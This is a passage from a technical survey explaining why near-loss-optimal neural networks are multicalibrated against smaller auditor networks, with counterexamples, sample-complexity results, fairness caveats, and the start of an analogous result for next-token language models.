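- The last two nodes add the correction and apply the cut-off. With z = f(x) + βc(x, f(x)), one node computes r = max(0, z − 1), and the other outputs max(0, z − r).

For example, if z = 1.3, then r = 0.3 and the output is 1. If z = −0.2, then r = 0 and the output is 0. The network computes f(x) only once and uses it in several places. An auditor's output may be negative, which a ReLU node can't produce, but the last two nodes can compute the auditor's final weighted sum themselves.

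Together with the reduction in loss, this means that any error a k-node auditor finds in f can be used to build a network with k + 2 more nodes and a lower loss. But f may still be a good choice among networks with n nodes, depending on how much the additional nodes improve the best achievable loss.

### Counting the exceptional sizes

Let OPT_n be the lowest expected squared loss achievable by any network with n nodes. A larger network can always imitate a smaller one by using its spare nodes to pass values along unchanged, so OPT_n never rises as n grows. It also always lies between 0 and 1. Fix a number α > 0 and call n an exceptional size if

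OPT_n − OPT_(n+k+2) > α,

that is, if k + 2 more nodes would lower the best achievable loss by more than α.

There can't be many exceptional sizes. If k = 1,000, for example, each step adds 1,002 nodes. In the list of sizes 0, 1,002, 2,004 and so on, each exceptional size accounts for a separate drop of more than α. The drops add up to at most 1, so the list contains at most 1/α exceptional sizes. The same is true of the lists that start at 1, 2, and so on up to 1,001. These 1,002 lists include every size, so there are at most 1,002/α exceptional sizes. For general k, the bound is (k + 2)/α.

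Now let n be any other size, and let f be ε-loss-optimal among networks with n nodes, which means that L(f) ≤ OPT_n + ε. If an auditor with k nodes has correlation β with the error, the corrected predictor h has n + k + 2 nodes, so its loss is at least OPT_(n+k+2). Therefore

β² ≤ L(f) − L(h) ≤ L(f) − OPT_(n+k+2) ≤ (OPT_n + ε) − (OPT_n − α) = α + ε.

This holds for every k-node auditor. Therefore, for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, every ε-loss-optimal network with n nodes is multicalibrated with tolerance √(α + ε) for all k-node auditors, which is the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues.

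The proof requires no assumptions about the ground truth. If no network of roughly this size can predict the outcomes better than a constant output of 1/2, then OPT_n stays near 0.25 over that range of sizes, and the theorem applies even though a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

The guarantee requires the network to be much larger than its auditors. If training reaches the minimum exactly (ε = 0) and the auditors have 1,000 nodes, a tolerance of 0.1 requires α = 0.01, which allows at most 100,200 exceptional sizes. A tolerance of 0.01 requires α = 0.0001, which allows up to 10,020,000. If a developer chose the size at random from the first ten million, the probability of an exceptional size would be at most about 1 percent at the looser tolerance. At the stricter one, the theorem doesn't rule out that all ten million are exceptional, but there may be none, since it gives only an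 upper limit. When training stops short of the minimum, ε adds to α, so with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03 the tolerance is 0.2.

This bound is somewhat higher than necessary because it assumes the loss could fall from 1 to 0. A single node can already output the population average, and adding more nodes can then reduce the loss by at most the variance of f*(x), which is at most 1/4. Excluding the network with no nodes, there are therefore at most (k + 2)/(4α) exceptional sizes, or 25,050 in the example with tolerance 0.1. The bound is even lower when the true probabilities vary little from case to case.

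Błasiok and colleagues state the theorem more generally, because the proof uses only one property of networks: correcting a predictor increases its size by a fixed amount. Decision trees also have this property if we measure size by depth. The predictor f is constant on each leaf, so attaching an auditor tree of depth k to every leaf yields a corrected tree that is only k levels deeper. Logistic regression lacks this property, because its correction in the earlier example needed two hidden units and logistic regression models have none.

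### Errors in the predictions themselves

An auditor can depend on the prediction alone, so the theorem also covers ordinary calibration. A network of about 50 nodes can match any 1-Lipschitz function on [0, 1] to within 0.01 by joining 50 straight segments. So if k is at least that large, the smooth calibration error of f is at most √(α + ε) + 0.01.

Network auditors can also detect errors that smooth calibration misses, because limiting the number of nodes doesn't limit how steep a function can be. In the earlier two-case example, with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, a three-node auditor can equal −1 up to 0.49, rise steeply, and equal 1 from 0.51 onward. This auditor's correlation with the error is 0.49. A near-optimal network at a non-exceptional size can't have an error this large when α + ε is small, so the theorem rules out the costly bet that a bound on the smooth calibration error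 alone would allow.

This doesn't extend to the expected calibration error in general. A network with k nodes can change direction only a limited number of times as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. If the errors alternate in sign across thousands of closely spaced predictions, an auditor with a few dozen nodes can't match all the sign changes.

### Errors within small groups

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population, and f predicts 0.7 for its members when the true rate is 0.5. The auditor that is 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere has β = 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.02. The theorem as stated rules out this error only if √(α + ε) is below 0.02, so α + ε must be below 0.0004.

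The proof supports a stronger conclusion. The correction in the lemma moves the group's predictions by only 0.02, from 0.7 to 0.68, which lowers the loss by 0.00076. Moving them to 0.5 lowers it by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 and uses the same number of nodes, since only a weight changes. The error is therefore impossible when α + ε is below 0.004, a condition ten times weaker.

The general bound, derived here from the proof and not stated in the paper, comes from choosing the best step size. By the same expansion of a square, correcting f by s·c(x, f(x)) lowers the loss by at least 2sβ − s²·E[c²]. This is largest at s = β/E[c²], where it equals β²/E[c²]. By the same argument as before, β² ≤ (α + ε)·E[c²]. For a group of share μ whose predictions are off by b on average, E[c²] = μ and |β| = μ|b|, so

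|b| ≤ √((α + ε)/μ).

The theorem as stated gives only a bound of √(α + ε)/μ. For α + ε = 0.0001, which corresponds to a tolerance of 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Group's share of the population | Largest average error, theorem as stated | Largest average error, refined bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 1 (no constraint) | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 1 (no constraint) | 0.32 |

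The group may also depend on the prediction. For example, it could be women with a predicted risk above 0.7, and μ would then be the share of the population that meets both conditions.

Liu and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for a single group, with the excess loss over the truth in place of α + ε. They also constructed cases in which the excess loss is on the order of 1/n while the gap for a group of share p is on the order of 1/√(pn), so the dependence on group size can't be improved in their setting. Their bound covers groups that x doesn't reveal, though the excess loss is then larger. In the network theorem, a k-node auditor must be able to identify the group from x and f(x). Such an auditor is continuous, so it may need a steep ramp instead of a jump at a sharp boundary, such as an age of exactly 65. The bound then uses E[c²] instead of the group's share.

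### A penalty on size

A developer can avoid exceptional sizes altogether by letting training choose the size and charging for each node. Błasiok and colleagues motivate this with the cost of running a large network. Suppose that n and f together minimize

L(f) + αn/(k + 2)

to within ε, over all sizes and all networks of each size. Then f is multicalibrated for all k-node auditors with tolerance √(α + ε), and there are no exceptions.

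Adding k + 2 nodes raises the regularization penalty by exactly α. If the larger network could lower the loss by more than α + ε, its total would be more than ε below that of f, which contradicts the choice of f. Hence L(f) ≤ OPT_(n+k+2) + α + ε, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This is the earlier argument about regularization and calibration, with the number of nodes as the measure of complexity.

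The penalty also limits the size of the network. The network that always outputs 0 has no nodes and a loss of at most 1, so an exact minimizer has at most (k + 2)/α nodes. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the penalty per node is about 0.00001, and the minimizer has at most 100,200 nodes. It is multicalibrated with tolerance 0.1 against auditors about a hundredth of that maximum size. For a tolerance of 0.01 with the same k, the penalty per node is about 0.0000001 and the limit is 10,020,000 nodes.

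### Cross-entropy

Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar theorem for cross-entropy, the loss developers usually use to train classifiers. As with the dual post-processing gap, the correction changes the logit and lowers the expected loss by at least 2β². The auditor takes the logit as input instead of the prediction, but this makes little difference. For example, a prediction is above 0.7 exactly when its logit is above about 0.847.

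Two details of the count change. A logit can be any real number, so the cut-off is unnecessary, and the step is k + 1 nodes instead of k + 2. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, but a network that always outputs a logit of 0 predicts 1/2 and has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. OPT_n therefore starts at no more than ln 2 and can never fall below 0. At all but at most ln 2·(k + 1)/α sizes, every ε-loss-optimal network is multicalibrated for k-node auditors with tolerance

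√((α + ε)/2).

With k = 1,000 and ε = 0, a tolerance of 0.1 requires α = 0.02, and there are at most 34,692 exceptional sizes. For a tolerance of 0.01, the bound rises to about 3.5 million. Both bounds are roughly a third of those for squared loss. The refinement for small groups also applies, so the average error in a group of share μ is at most √((α + ε)/(2μ)).

### What training on one loss implies for the others

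The theorem makes near-optimal networks omnipredictors against smaller networks, and the simulated outcomes used in outcome indistinguishability offer a short way to see this. Let a be any rule that chooses an action a(x) for each case. Replace each real label with a simulated one that is 1 with probability f(x). The rule's expected loss on the real labels minus its expected loss on the simulated ones is

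E[(ℓ(1, a(x)) − ℓ(0, a(x))) · (y − f(x))].

This is the correlation between an auditor and the error of f. If a network with k nodes can compute ℓ(1, a(x)) − ℓ(0, a(x)), and this difference lies in [−1, 1], the two expected losses differ by at most the tolerance γ.

We apply this to a rival network and to the rule that trusts f. On the simulated labels, f(x) is the true probability, so no rival can have a lower loss than that rule. Switching back to the real labels changes each loss by at most γ, so the rival's loss can be lower by at most 2γ. The loss doesn't have to be convex, because the auditors can evaluate it directly. In the setting of Gopalan and colleagues, where auditors have access only to the rival's output, the result can fail for nonconvex losses.

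For absolute error, the difference is 1 − 2a(x), which takes only one more node than the rival. The rule that treats f's predictions as true probabilities outputs 1 when the prediction is above 1/2 and 0 when it is below, and a steep ramp of a few nodes approximates this rule arbitrarily well. A network trained only on squared loss, with tolerance 0.01, is therefore at most about 0.02 worse on absolute error than any rival with fewer than k nodes, even one trained specifically for absolute error. The guarantee covers only rivals much smaller than the network, which resolves the apparent conflict with omniprediction. A rival with n nodes that minimizes absolute error directly may still do much better.

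## Counterexamples and limits of the network theorem

The network theorem of Błasiok and colleagues assumes that the network's size isn't one of the exceptional sizes, that the model class can incorporate an auditor's correction, that training ends near the lowest achievable loss, and that the loss is averaged over the whole population instead of a training sample. A developer can choose the model class but usually can't verify the other three conditions.

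### Exceptional sizes

The bound of (k + 2)/α exceptional sizes comes from a counting argument, and the true number could be much smaller. The lowest loss of a network of a given size is hard to compute, so Błasiok and colleagues tested the argument on a simpler class, the n-juntas. An n-junta is any function of m bits that depends on at most n of them, and n replaces the number of nodes as the measure of size. Correcting an n-junta with an auditor that depends on k bits gives an (n + k)-junta, so the same count applies. For all but at most k/α values of n, every ε-loss-optimal n-junta is multiaccurate with tolerance √(α + ε) for all auditors that are k-juntas.

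The lower bound uses majority votes. Let x consist of m independent fair bits, with m odd, and let the label be 1 if more than half of them are 1. Take any predictor f that depends on at most m − k bits, with k odd. As the auditor c, take the majority of k bits that f ignores, written as 1 or −1. This auditor is independent of f(x) and averages to zero, so its correlation with the error y − f(x) is simply E[c(x)·y]. The majority of a few bits tends to agree with the majority of all of them, and Błasiok and colleagues prove that

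E[c(x)·y] > (1/π)·√(k/m).

With k = 11 and m = 111, the right-hand side is 0.1002. The majority of 11 bits agrees with the majority of all 111 a little more than 60 percent of the time. Every predictor that reads at most 100 bits is therefore biased by more than 0.10 against the majority of 11 bits that it has not read. This holds whether or not the predictor minimizes the loss, so no training method could avoid the error.

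In this example, all 101 sizes from 0 to 100 fail at a tolerance of 0.1. With α = 0.01, the counting argument allows up to 1,100 failing sizes, or 275 if we use the fact that a constant prediction of 1/2 already has a loss of 0.25. More generally, for every k and every α up to about 0.025, Błasiok and colleagues construct a population with at least k/(6π²α) failing sizes, so the counting argument is tight for juntas up to a constant factor.

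The example shows little about networks, because a single node can add up all 111 bits. Two nodes can compute the label exactly by subtracting 55 from the number of 1s and cutting off the result at 0 and 1, so the lowest loss is 0 from n = 2 onward. Networks may have far fewer exceptional sizes than (k + 2)/α, but this is an open question, and a proof would have to use something about networks beyond their ability to absorb corrections.

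If the lowest loss falls smoothly with size, the guarantee can be much better than the count suggests. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that

OPT_n = constant + n^(−0.3).

For a network with a million nodes and auditors with 10,000, adding 10,002 nodes lowers the best achievable loss by about 0.00005. If training reaches the minimum, the error bound is the square root of that decrease, about 0.007. The bound rises to about 0.02 for auditors with 100,000 nodes and about 0.055 for auditors as large as the network. The counting argument alone is useless here, because with α = 0.00005 it allows 200 million exceptional sizes.

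No one has proved that OPT_n behaves this way on real tasks. Curves of loss against network size are measured on trained networks, whose loss is only an upper bound on OPT_n. These curves could therefore be smooth even if the best achievable loss drops suddenly.

### Model classes that cannot absorb the correction

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum f(x) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … of fixed features, such as indicators of the town and the season. The derivative of the expected squared loss with respect to the weight w_j is

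−2·E[c_j(x) · (y − f(x))].

At the minimum every such derivative is zero, so the error is uncorrelated with every feature, and the predictor is multiaccurate for the features and their weighted sums. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extends this to logistic regression and other generalized linear models, including versions that penalize the sum of the absolute weights. In logistic regression with a penalty of λ times that sum, the error's correlation with each feature is at most λ. The same reasoning applies to the last layer of a network. Błasiok and colleagues use it to explain a 2019 result by Kim and colleagues, who showed that retraining the last layer with cross-entropy gives multiaccuracy for the features that the previous layer computes.

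But a linear model is only guaranteed to be multiaccurate. Suppose the forecaster for the two towns fits a linear model with one term for the town and one for the season, and the four kinds of day are equally common.

| Kind of day | True chance of rain | Linear forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coast, winter | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Coast, summer | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Inland, winter | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Inland, summer | 0.3 | 0.2 |

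Her average forecast is right for each town and each season. Yet when she forecasts 50 percent, it rains on only 40 percent of those days. The auditor that equals −1 when the forecast is 0.5 and 1 otherwise has a correlation of 0.1 with the error. The corresponding correction would lower the squared loss by 0.01, but it depends on the combination of town and season, which a sum of separate town and season terms can't express. As in the logistic-regression counterexample, the class contains calibrated predictors, such as one that forecasts 0.65 on the coast and 0.35 inland, but their loss is higher than hers.

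Gopalan and colleagues repair this by alternating between a step that restores multiaccuracy and a step that recalibrates the output. Each step lowers the squared loss, so the procedure ends after a limited number of rounds. In the example, one recalibration turns 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 into the true chances. In general, the procedure produces a predictor that is both calibrated and multiaccurate. Those two properties together are still weaker than multicalibration, and the predictor is no longer linear.

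A network can incorporate the correction only if it can combine the input with its own finished prediction. The theorem's networks can always do this, because any node may feed into any later one. Architectures with skip connections, such as residual networks and transformers, can also do it if the values they carry past intermediate layers still contain the information that the auditor uses. In a plain layered network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so the input is no longer available once the network has computed f(x), unless extra nodes have copied it forward. Copying a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 extra nodes in every layer.

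Simpler auditors need much less. Suppose g(x) is 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere, and u is a function of the prediction with values between 0 and 1. A layered network can compute g(x) alongside f(x) and carry that one number forward. A single node then computes

max(0, g(x) + u(f(x)) − 1),

which equals g(x)·u(f(x)). However, the correction still adds layers after the prediction, so the theorem doesn't cover a developer who enlarges her network only by widening it. Błasiok and colleagues point out that their general theorem yields versions for particular architectures, but they don't work them out.

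Decision trees can absorb corrections, but no known algorithm provably minimizes the squared loss over them. Efficient algorithms exist for linear models, which can't absorb corrections. Błasiok and colleagues ask whether any class of models can both absorb corrections and have such an algorithm, and they suggest that a general impossibility theorem might rule this out.

### Training that stops above the minimum

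The theorem's tolerance is √(α + ε), so a training gap ε of 0.01 allows an error of 0.1 even if α is zero. A network that reports 0.6 for a fair coin, for example, has a gap and an error of this size. With the same gap, even the refined bound for small groups is 1 for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, which is no constraint. A developer can't measure the gap because she doesn't know OPT_n.

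The gap can also be large but hard to detect. Let x consist of 50 fair bits, and let the label be their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. A predictor that always outputs 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, and its post-processing gap is zero. Its average is also correct in every group that depends on 49 or fewer of the bits. But the auditor that is 1 when the number of 1s is odd and −1 when it is even has correlation 1/2 with the error y − f(x), because the error is always half the auditor's value.

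This auditor is a small network. The number of 1s is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the parity flips each time that number increases by one, so the network only has to compute a zigzag function of the sum. According to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025), a single hidden layer with one more ReLU node than there are bits is enough. For 50 bits, that makes 51 hidden nodes and an output node, so the lowest achievable loss is 0 with 52 or more nodes. The constant predictor has a loss of 0.25. For this gap of 0.25, the theorem allows an error of √0.25 = 1/2, which is exactly the error the parity auditor detects.

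### When gradient descent fails to learn a parity

Training may not find the parity network. Kearns proved in 1998 that any algorithm that learns only through approximate averages over the data needs exponentially many of them for some parity. Gradient descent learns this way when it averages the gradient over many examples. There are 2^d parities on d bits, one for each subset of the bits, and any two of them are uncorrelated, so each average gives little information about which parity is the right one.

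Shoshani and Shamir point out that this doesn't explain why gradient descent also fails on one fixed parity, such as the parity of all the bits. An algorithm could have that function built in. They prove that gradient descent with added Gaussian noise fails on every fixed parity of enough bits when the network has one hidden layer, ReLU nodes and Gaussian starting weights. The network's correlation with a parity of s bits stays below exp(−s/18) unless the number of steps is exponential in s. The gradient is exponentially small at nearly all weights, so the noise dominates and the weights move at random.

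The constants make the theorem apply only to very large problems. With 1,000 hidden nodes, a million steps and noise of variance 1, it requires a parity of roughly 2,200 bits. In experiments, standard training fails at moderate sizes, so the theorem probably understates the difficulty. The theorem also covers only the correlation loss, −y·f(x) with labels of 1 and −1, not squared loss on this network.

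Whether a network can learn a parity can depend on its starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the parity of all d bits in a polynomial number of steps if each starting weight in the hidden layer is 1 or −1 at random. If the bits are also written as 1 and −1, the weighted sum at a hidden node depends only on how many inputs disagree in sign with their weights. Whether that number is odd or even determines the parity, up to a sign that is fixed for the node, so each hidden node starts with usable information about the parity. Gaussian starting weights make this relationship less clear, and Abbe and colleagues prove that the same training then does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps. They regard the 1 or −1 start as a special case because it tolerates only a little noise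 in the weights, on the order of 1/d.

Networks can learn parities of a few bits among many, but the data needed grows quickly with the number of bits in the parity. According to Abbe and colleagues, gradient descent on standard networks can learn the parity of s unknown bits out of d from about d^(s−1) examples, for any fixed s. With 50 bits, this is roughly 2,500 examples for s = 3 and 2 × 10^15 for s = 10. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture of the same form for the number of steps when training uses one fresh example at a time. It also describes a variant of gradient descent that needs only about log d steps, but each step uses about d^(s−1) examples.

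Gradient descent can have difficulty minimizing the loss because of saddle points, where the loss is almost flat although some direction eventually leads down. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, a simplified model that combines its inputs by multiplication along a tree. These models can represent parities, but gradient descent can't learn all of those parities efficiently. Yet if the model can represent the target exactly, every local minimum (a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss) with the smallest possible weights for its function is also a global minimum. For the parity of 50 bits, a small step of length r from one half-learned solution lowers the loss by an amount on the order of r^25 at most. Ordinary networks may behave differently, since some of them have bad local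 minima.

Training can succeed if the data include intermediate steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from partial parities, and can then learn to output the answer directly as training gradually removes those steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all bits with intermediate steps, and a much worse one without them. In experiments in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model trained on increasingly long parities did clearly better when it also learned its own intermediate representations. All of these methods add something to training on inputs and final labels, so they don't show that minimizing an ordinary loss would find the parity.

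Furman and colleagues observe that deep learning works well in practice, so real tasks must differ from these worst cases. But the theorem guarantees multicalibration against every auditor of a given size, and auditors with only 12 nodes can compute the parity of any 10 bits. If a population contained such a pattern among 50 bits, ordinary training would very likely miss it, and so would a checker who trained her own auditor by gradient descent. She would find it immediately if she knew which bits to count or used Gaussian elimination, which recovers a noise-free parity from about as many examples as there are bits.

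### From a training sample to the population

The theorem is about the average loss over a population, which must be the one on which people will use the predictor. If training makes a single pass through the data, every example is new to the network, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss and training works on the right objective throughout. The gap ε may still be large, because the data may run out while the loss is well above the minimum.

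With repeated passes over the training data, a network can lower the training loss by memorizing labels, as image classifiers did around 2017. Błasiok and colleagues consider the theorem most relevant to single-pass training. They noted in 2023 that developers train most large language models in a single pass, and cited evidence that networks trained with repeated passes often generalize similarly to those trained in one.

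A version of the theorem for repeated passes would follow from standard generalization bounds, which limit the difference between training loss and population loss when the sample is large compared with the number of weights. Błasiok and colleagues find this route unsatisfactory because current bounds are too loose to describe real networks. It would also take a lot of data. A tolerance of 0.01 requires the two losses to agree to within about 0.0001 for every network in the class. The average over N examples typically has an error on the order of 1/√N, so this would take roughly 100 million examples for a single fixed network, and more to cover the whole class.

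### How much data multicalibration needs

Several papers from 2026 study how many examples any method needs for multicalibration, whether or not it minimizes a loss. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, for a target error γ, about γ^−3 examples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as γ shrinks. Calibration alone needs only about γ^−2, because a predictor can output the estimated population average for everyone. For γ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, multicalibration needs a million examples and calibration needs ten thousand.

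The γ^−3 lower bound is for a version of the expected calibration error. Each group's total is the sum of the absolute average errors at each predicted value, weighted by the number of group members that receive that value. The error is the largest total over the groups. This is equivalent to allowing auditors whose sign can be set separately at each predicted value. Small networks can't generally represent such auditors, so the lower bound doesn't automatically apply to the error in the network theorem.

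The extra factor of 1/γ comes from a population with roughly 1/γ inputs, whose true probabilities rise in small steps. With a modest collection of groups, any multicalibrated predictor must be accurate on nearly every input. Estimating one probability to within γ takes about γ^−2 examples, and there are about 1/γ probabilities to estimate. If the number of groups is fixed, the extra factor disappears. For example, three groups divide the population into at most eight cells, and predicting the average in each cell is enough.

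The algorithm that achieves γ^−3 goes through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a class as large as all small networks. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) studies a learner that can access the class only through empirical risk minimization, a subroutine that returns the auditor that best fits a set of weighted examples. The error is the same sum over predicted values, with auditors that take the values 1 and −1. The VC dimension d measures the richness of the class. It is the largest number of points that the auditors can label in every possible way.

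| Goal | Error measure | Examples needed, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | Sum over predicted values | γ^−2 |
| Multicalibration, going through the class | Largest such sum for any one auditor | γ^−3 + d·γ^−2 are enough |
| Multicalibration through the subroutine | Same | d·γ^−3 |
| Swap multicalibration | Auditor may change with the predicted value | d·γ^−3 |

With d = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, going through the class takes on the order of 11 million examples, and using the subroutine takes a billion. Okoroafor proves that this increase is unavoidable for learners that make polynomially many calls to the subroutine, as long as d is at least about 1/γ and at most polynomial in it. The hard classes contain hidden parameters, so the result doesn't show that learning is hard for any class written out explicitly, such as small networks. For some classes, learning a multicalibrated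 predictor is also easier than measuring the multicalibration error of a given one. Approximating that error closely can be NP-hard even when the subroutine is fast.

Multicalibration can require more examples when outcomes take more than two values. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) study predictors that report several related quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a hospital stay. They show that, under regularity conditions, r ≥ 2 such quantities require about γ^−(r+2) examples when error is measured by summing the absolute violations over all combinations of predicted values. For mean, variance and skewness, that is γ^−5. If the label is 0 or 1, the mean already determines the variance and skewness.

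These lower bounds hold for every method, except the one that covers only learners restricted to the subroutine. The general bounds therefore also apply to loss minimization when the goal is the same error. The upper bounds are for algorithms designed for multicalibration and do not show how much data a network trained on an ordinary loss would need.

### The authors' warnings about fairness

Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that minimizing loss guarantees fairness. Multicalibration is only one notion of fairness, and its protection weakens for smaller groups. It also covers only groups that an auditor can identify from the input. Race, for example, may be missing from the data and impossible to compute from the rest of it. The forecaster who doesn't know which town she is forecasting for is off by 20 percentage points in each town. Yet her forecast of 0.4 has the lowest loss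 any network could achieve with her information, so she satisfies the theorem with α = 0 and ε = 0 at every network size that can output a constant.

They also acknowledge that the theorem gives no guidance on choosing k, and that its assumption of unlimited data and computation is highly unrealistic. They think a developer with a specific list of groups to protect should look beyond the loss and consider changing the architecture, collecting more data or adding features. Checking those groups directly doesn't conflict with minimizing the loss, because correcting any sizeable error found this way can also reduce the loss.

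## Proof for language models trained on next-token prediction

The theorem of Błasiok and colleagues covers predictors of a single yes-or-no label. A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a parallel theorem for such models. If a model has the lowest next-token loss of any model its size, and a slightly larger model could lower the loss only a little, then no small distinguisher can reliably tell the model's next k tokens from real ones. In this section, k is the number of tokens the distinguisher examines, ℓ is its size, and ε is the limit on its advantage. Earlier, k was the auditor's size and ε was the training gap.

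### Next-token loss and distinguishers

Let p be the distribution of training documents, each n tokens long, and let q be the model. The next-token loss L(q) is the average, over documents and positions i, of

ln(1/q(x_i | x_1 … x_(i−1))).

The next-token loss is cross-entropy with more than two possible outcomes, and it is a proper loss. Multiplied by n, it equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, E[ln(p(x)/q(x))] for documents x drawn from p. The divergence is zero only if q = p. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so any reduction in the next-token loss reduces the divergence by n times as much.

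A distinguisher d takes the text before position i and the k tokens from i onward, and outputs 1 (a flag) or 0. Its advantage a is the share of positions at which it flags the model's continuation minus the share at which it flags the real one. For example, a distinguisher that checks arithmetic has an advantage of 0.2 if it flags 30 percent of the model's continuations and 10 percent of the real ones. Cao and Vempala point out that many evaluations of language models, such as tests of correctness or factual accuracy, have this form.

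In both cases the text before position i is real, so the definition doesn't test how the model continues its own writing beyond k tokens, where early mistakes could lead to later ones.

A model close enough to p passes every test of this kind. If its loss exceeds the lowest possible by δ per token, then a ≤ √(kδ/2), however large the distinguisher is. With k = 10, the bound guarantees an advantage of at most 0.1 only if the excess is at most 0.002. A developer can't measure the excess because she doesn't know the entropy of the text. The proof therefore compares the model with slightly larger ones, as the proof of the network theorem does.

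### How a next-token distinguisher lowers the loss

The proof's central lemma extends a result for k = 1 by Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022). In *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, they asked why generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a distinguisher, had succeeded with images but not with text. They answered that training against a distinguisher is an indirect way to lower the log loss, which a language model can minimize directly.

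Suppose d has advantage a in judging the next token y after a prefix s. Make the flagged tokens less likely by defining

q′(y | s) = q(y | s) · e^(−a·d(s, y)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. On a real token y, the log loss falls by −a·d(s, y) − ln Z(s). Because ln Z ≤ Z − 1 and e^(−r) ≤ 1 − r + r²/2 for r ≥ 0, the term −ln Z(s) is at least a times the probability that d flags the model's token, minus a²/2. Averaging over real text, the loss falls by at least

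a·a − a²/2 = a²/2.

If the arithmetic checker flags 30 percent of the model's tokens after every prefix and 10 percent of real tokens, the correction multiplies the probability of each flagged token by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the flagged share of the model's tokens from 30 to 26 percent and reduces the loss by about 0.036, more than the guaranteed 0.02.

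Alvarez-Melis and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that finds a distinguisher, applies the correction and repeats. Starting from uniform probabilities over 50,000 tokens, it needs fewer than 2,200 rounds to reduce the advantage of every distinguisher it can find below 0.1. They had first considered distinguishers that judge whole texts, but the scaling factor is then a sum over every possible text, whereas with next-token distinguishers it is a sum over the vocabulary.

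They also observed that a developer could skip the distinguishers and train a larger model, although they didn't prove that this works. The result depends on whether the model class can express the correction. Suppose a model treats human ages as uniform between 0 and some maximum. Minimizing log loss requires a maximum of 119, the age of the oldest living person when they wrote, because any lower maximum gives her age a probability of zero. The fitted model then puts about 17 percent of people at 100 or older. Anyone can see that this is false, but no uniform distribution can express the correction.

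### Windows of k tokens

With k > 1, windows that start at neighbouring positions overlap, so a model can't reweight all of them at once. Reweighting only the best one would reduce the KL divergence by an amount that doesn't grow with the document, so the number of corrections would depend on n. Cao and Vempala sort the windows into k groups by starting position, so that windows within a group don't overlap. With k = 10, for example, one group contains the windows that start at positions 1, 11, 21 and so on. Since the average advantage over all positions is a, at least one group has an average advantage of a or more.

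The corrected model multiplies the probability of every flagged block in this group by e^(−a) and rescales. By the argument for a single token, each block lowers the divergence by a²/2 on average. A group contains at least n/(2k) blocks, so the total reduction is at least

(n/(2k)) · (a²/2) = a²n/(4k),

or a²/(4k) per token of next-token loss.

To generate text one token at a time, the corrected model has to account for the tokens that could come later in the block. Suppose the only tokens are 0 and 1, real text never has two 1s in a row, and the original model gives each token a probability of 0.5. A distinguisher with k = 2 that flags the block 11 has an advantage of 0.25. The correction lowers the probability of that block from 0.25 to about 0.206. The corrected model therefore starts a block with 1 about 47 percent of the time and follows that 1 with another about 44 percent of the time.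 In general, it computes each probability by adding up the reweighted probabilities of all k-token blocks that agree with the tokens so far. For k = 10, there are 1,024 possible blocks with a vocabulary of two tokens and about 10^47 with a vocabulary of 50,000.

### Building the correction into a recurrent network

The theorem is about recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one token at a time and use hidden nodes to carry information from one token to the next. In Cao and Vempala's definition, nodes may multiply and divide as well as compute the ReLU function, and the network may update its nodes many times before it reads the next token. The network's running time is the number of updates per token.

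To evaluate all the blocks, the network has to return to the same memory state before each one. A simple solution keeps two copies of the network, one to store the state and one to try out continuations. But this doubles the size with each correction, so the size grows exponentially. Cao and Vempala copy only the hidden nodes. If the model has N nodes, of which H are hidden, and the distinguisher has ℓ nodes, of which h are hidden, the corrected model has

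N + H + ℓ + h + 7k + 25 nodes, of which H + h + 6k + 17 are hidden.

The number of hidden nodes therefore grows linearly with the number of corrections, and the total size grows quadratically. The running time grows much faster, because each correction multiplies it by at least k(V^k + 1), where V is the number of possible tokens. For V = 2 and k = 10, that is a factor of at least 10,250.

### Training two sizes

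The developer doesn't need to find a distinguisher or apply any correction. Cao and Vempala define a series of limits on network size. Step i allows 17(ℓ + k)i² nodes, 12(ℓ + k)i of them hidden, and the running time also grows at each step. Correcting any network within the limits of one step gives a network within the limits of the next. So if a distinguisher with at most ℓ nodes has advantage a against the best model at some step, the minimum loss at the next step is at least a²/(4k) lower.

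The training procedure follows from this:

1. Choose a starting step at random between 4k·ln V/ε² and 44k·ln V/ε².
2. Minimize the next-token loss at this step and at the next one.
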